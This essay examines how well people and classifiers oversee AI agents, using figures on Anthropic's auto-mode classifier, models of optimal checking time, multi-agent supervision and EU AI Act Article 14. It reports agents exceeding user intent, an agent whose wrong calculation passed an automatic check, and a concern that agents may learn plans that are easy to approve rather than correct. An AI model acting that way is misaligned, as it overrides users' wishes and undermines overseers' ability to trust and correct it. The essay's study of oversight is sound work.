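A company can add an automated check. Anthropic's is a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block each action. For the experiment with planted dangerous commands, Anthropic reported how often the classifier and the testers agreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

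| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or 5%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Together, people and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

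In the company with 10 harmful actions a week, the classifier alone would let about 1.1 through. If a person also had to approve every action, they would catch about 0.06 of those a week, or one for every 175,000 actions they reviewed. Adding the classifier to a person's review helps far more, lowering the number of harmful actions that get through each week from 8.6 to about 1.

Some commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous. But real users may have an advantage over hired testers because they know what they meant by their own requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the code's shared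 history.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the classifier. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, so this doesn't contradict the 11% in the later experiment. But an employee had refused each of the 52 actions or it had been flagged afterwards, so the test doesn't measure how often the classifier misses harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, which suggests that invented examples can be easier to catch than real ones.

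The classifier also trades misses against false alarms, as people do. Its quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked the blocked actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At those final rates, the company's classifier would block about 48 actions a week, 8 of them harmful. A person could review all 48 carefully, but would never see the two or so harmful actions that the classifier had allowed.

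### When a check pays for itself

Checking takes time, so the company also has to decide which actions are worth it. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the detection rate, C the cost of a harmful action that gets through and k the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × C. With one, it is k + p × (1 − d) × C. The check pays for itself when

p × d × C > k

If each check takes ten seconds, checking all 10,000 actions takes about 28 hours. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the supervisor catches an average of 1.36 of the 10 harmful actions, or about one per 20 hours of checking. The checks are worthwhile only if preventing a harmful action is worth more than 20 hours of work. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable and detection falls to 5%, catching one harmful action takes more than 550 hours.

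Some actions are worth checking for much longer than ten seconds, though. If 1% of permanent deletions are harmful, each harmful one wastes 100 hours, and a careful check catches 39% of them, it's worth spending up to 23 minutes checking every deletion. Under this rule, it's therefore better to check a few dangerous actions thoroughly than to glance at everything.

False alarms and the time needed to fix an error make checking less worthwhile than this rule implies. The rule is also based on the company's interests. An employee who loses nothing from a missed error may have little reason to check even when the company would benefit, as the earlier pay example showed.

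The detection rate also depends on how long people choose to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice for someone who checks an AI's draft. In the model's main example, the checker takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. An error takes ten minutes to fix if the checker finds it and wastes 600 minutes if nobody does, so finding one saves 590 minutes.

Another minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is still there. It is therefore worth spending as long as

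chance of a remaining error × 1/5 × 590 > 1

The checker should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to 1/118, or 0.85%. The table applies this threshold to drafts of different quality.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts that still have an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
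| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the checker saves 17 minutes per draft, but just as many errors get through. The finished work improves only once the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. The detection rate falls from 97% to 15% even though this checker never tires and its trust in the AI matches the AI's actual reliability. This supports Moray and Inagaki's point that misses alone don't prove complacency.

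The model assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error, but a code reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe won't. Errors that the checker can't recognize get through however long the check lasts, so a better AI does reduce the number of these that escape. Lijo also notes that the constant escape rate depends on the assumed shape of the search, and that the rate drifts under other shapes.

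### When people have the error rate wrong

The time someone spends on a draft doesn't show all the harm of trusting an AI too much. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks a fairly unreliable AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the extra missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes, because unnecessary checking does less harm than missed errors.

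Lijo tested how a misstated error rate affects AI reviewers, not people. An AI model reviewed 40 financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings. Twelve of the briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer missed none of the errors. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

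According to the reviewer's instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours, so a full check saved time only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. Skipping the check was therefore the right decision given the 3% figure, but that figure was wrong. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error.

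People can also overestimate an agent's reliability from experience, because they don't know about the errors they miss. Someone who notices only 13.6% of an agent's errors will think it is about seven times as reliable as it is.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful, an examiner who never misses a harmful action has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no harmful ones. An examiner who catches only 39% of harmful actions has to check about 7,700 and find none.

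### Watching without approving

A person who must approve each action has to make a decision, but in human-on-the-loop supervision, doing nothing has the same effect as approving. The agent's log looks the same whether the person read every line or none of it, so a week without interventions could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody noticed them.

The person supervising also has to notice harmful actions in time to stop them. If someone notices 39% of harmful actions, but only half of those in time, they stop just under 20% of them. As Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a stop button doesn't change this unless the person knows when to press it.

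More errors get past a person who supervises several agents at once. Suppose a person watches four agents but can look at only one screen at a time, and each harmful action is over within a second or two. They will be looking at the right screen for about a quarter of those actions. If they recognize 39% of the harmful actions they see, they will catch about 10% overall. When a problem stays visible for longer, dividing attention may only delay detection, as it did for the students who monitored 16 aircraft.

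Agents that work together can also fail in ways that no single screen shows. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs. They also argue that agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

In one test that Passi and Singh describe, a team of five agents had to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A person supervising them live would have to keep up with the messages as they appeared.

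Showing supervisors less information can help if it's the right information. Passi and Singh observed a biology lab that was testing agents on videos of walking flies. A researcher there used a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so if they don't, he can tell something has gone wrong before reading any code. But the graph may not reveal other errors. It can look fine even when the agent has attached each label to the wrong video frame.

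### Proposals for better oversight

Mitchell and colleagues want to make people better at catching errors. They argue that current agents push people out of the loop, partly because people who rely on agents lose the skills they need to supervise them. They also worry that if companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

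Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add some friction, such as asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also propose that employers add breaks, rotate staff, plant known errors and keep people from approving work that they benefit from. They reject the idea that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent takes actions. They acknowledge that users may dislike the friction and that measuring people's attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

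Their concern is reasonable, but the proposals go beyond the evidence. Few of them have been tested on people who supervise agents. Radiologists who rated mammograms before seeing an AI's rating followed its mistakes almost as often as those who hadn't. They have not measured the feedback loop, though it is a plausible prediction.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, puts more weight on limiting the damage a failure can do. Samir Passi is an author of both papers and they agree on a lot, but this one treats failure as a normal part of using agents, which organizations should plan for. It proposes that developers let users restrict an agent's access before it starts and trace each part of the result back to the steps that produced it. Employers would keep records, report incidents and decide in advance who can halt an agent or revoke its passwords. In the formulas, restricting access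 lowers the error rate or the harm an error does, so it helps even when the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

These measures still depend on someone noticing a failure. In the biology lab, an agent that was supposed to average the speeds of all the flies used one fly's speed instead. That speed happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the automatic check. Researchers found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had got its answer.

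Anthropic prefers to automate routine approvals and keep people for the decisions that matter most. Control returns to the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also concedes that using the classifier is arguably worse than having a person check every action carefully.

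The break-even rule supports this division of labor, because a careful check is more useful when an error would do more harm. But the testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic hasn't reported whether people become more careful when they see only the important commands.

European law also relies on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that the design must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

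These duties haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from December 2, 2027, to AI systems in certain sensitive fields, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement among the sensitive fields, and medical devices, toys and lifts among the products. An agent that tidies up a software project would usually fall outside both groups.

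Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. When Skitka and her colleagues warned flight crews about it, the crews followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the computer had failed to announce. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Separate checks should help, but two people can still make the same mistake, as happens in breast screening.

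Regulators will also find it hard to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can press a stop button to confirm that it works, but someone has to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches to find out whether the overseer would press it in time. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate.
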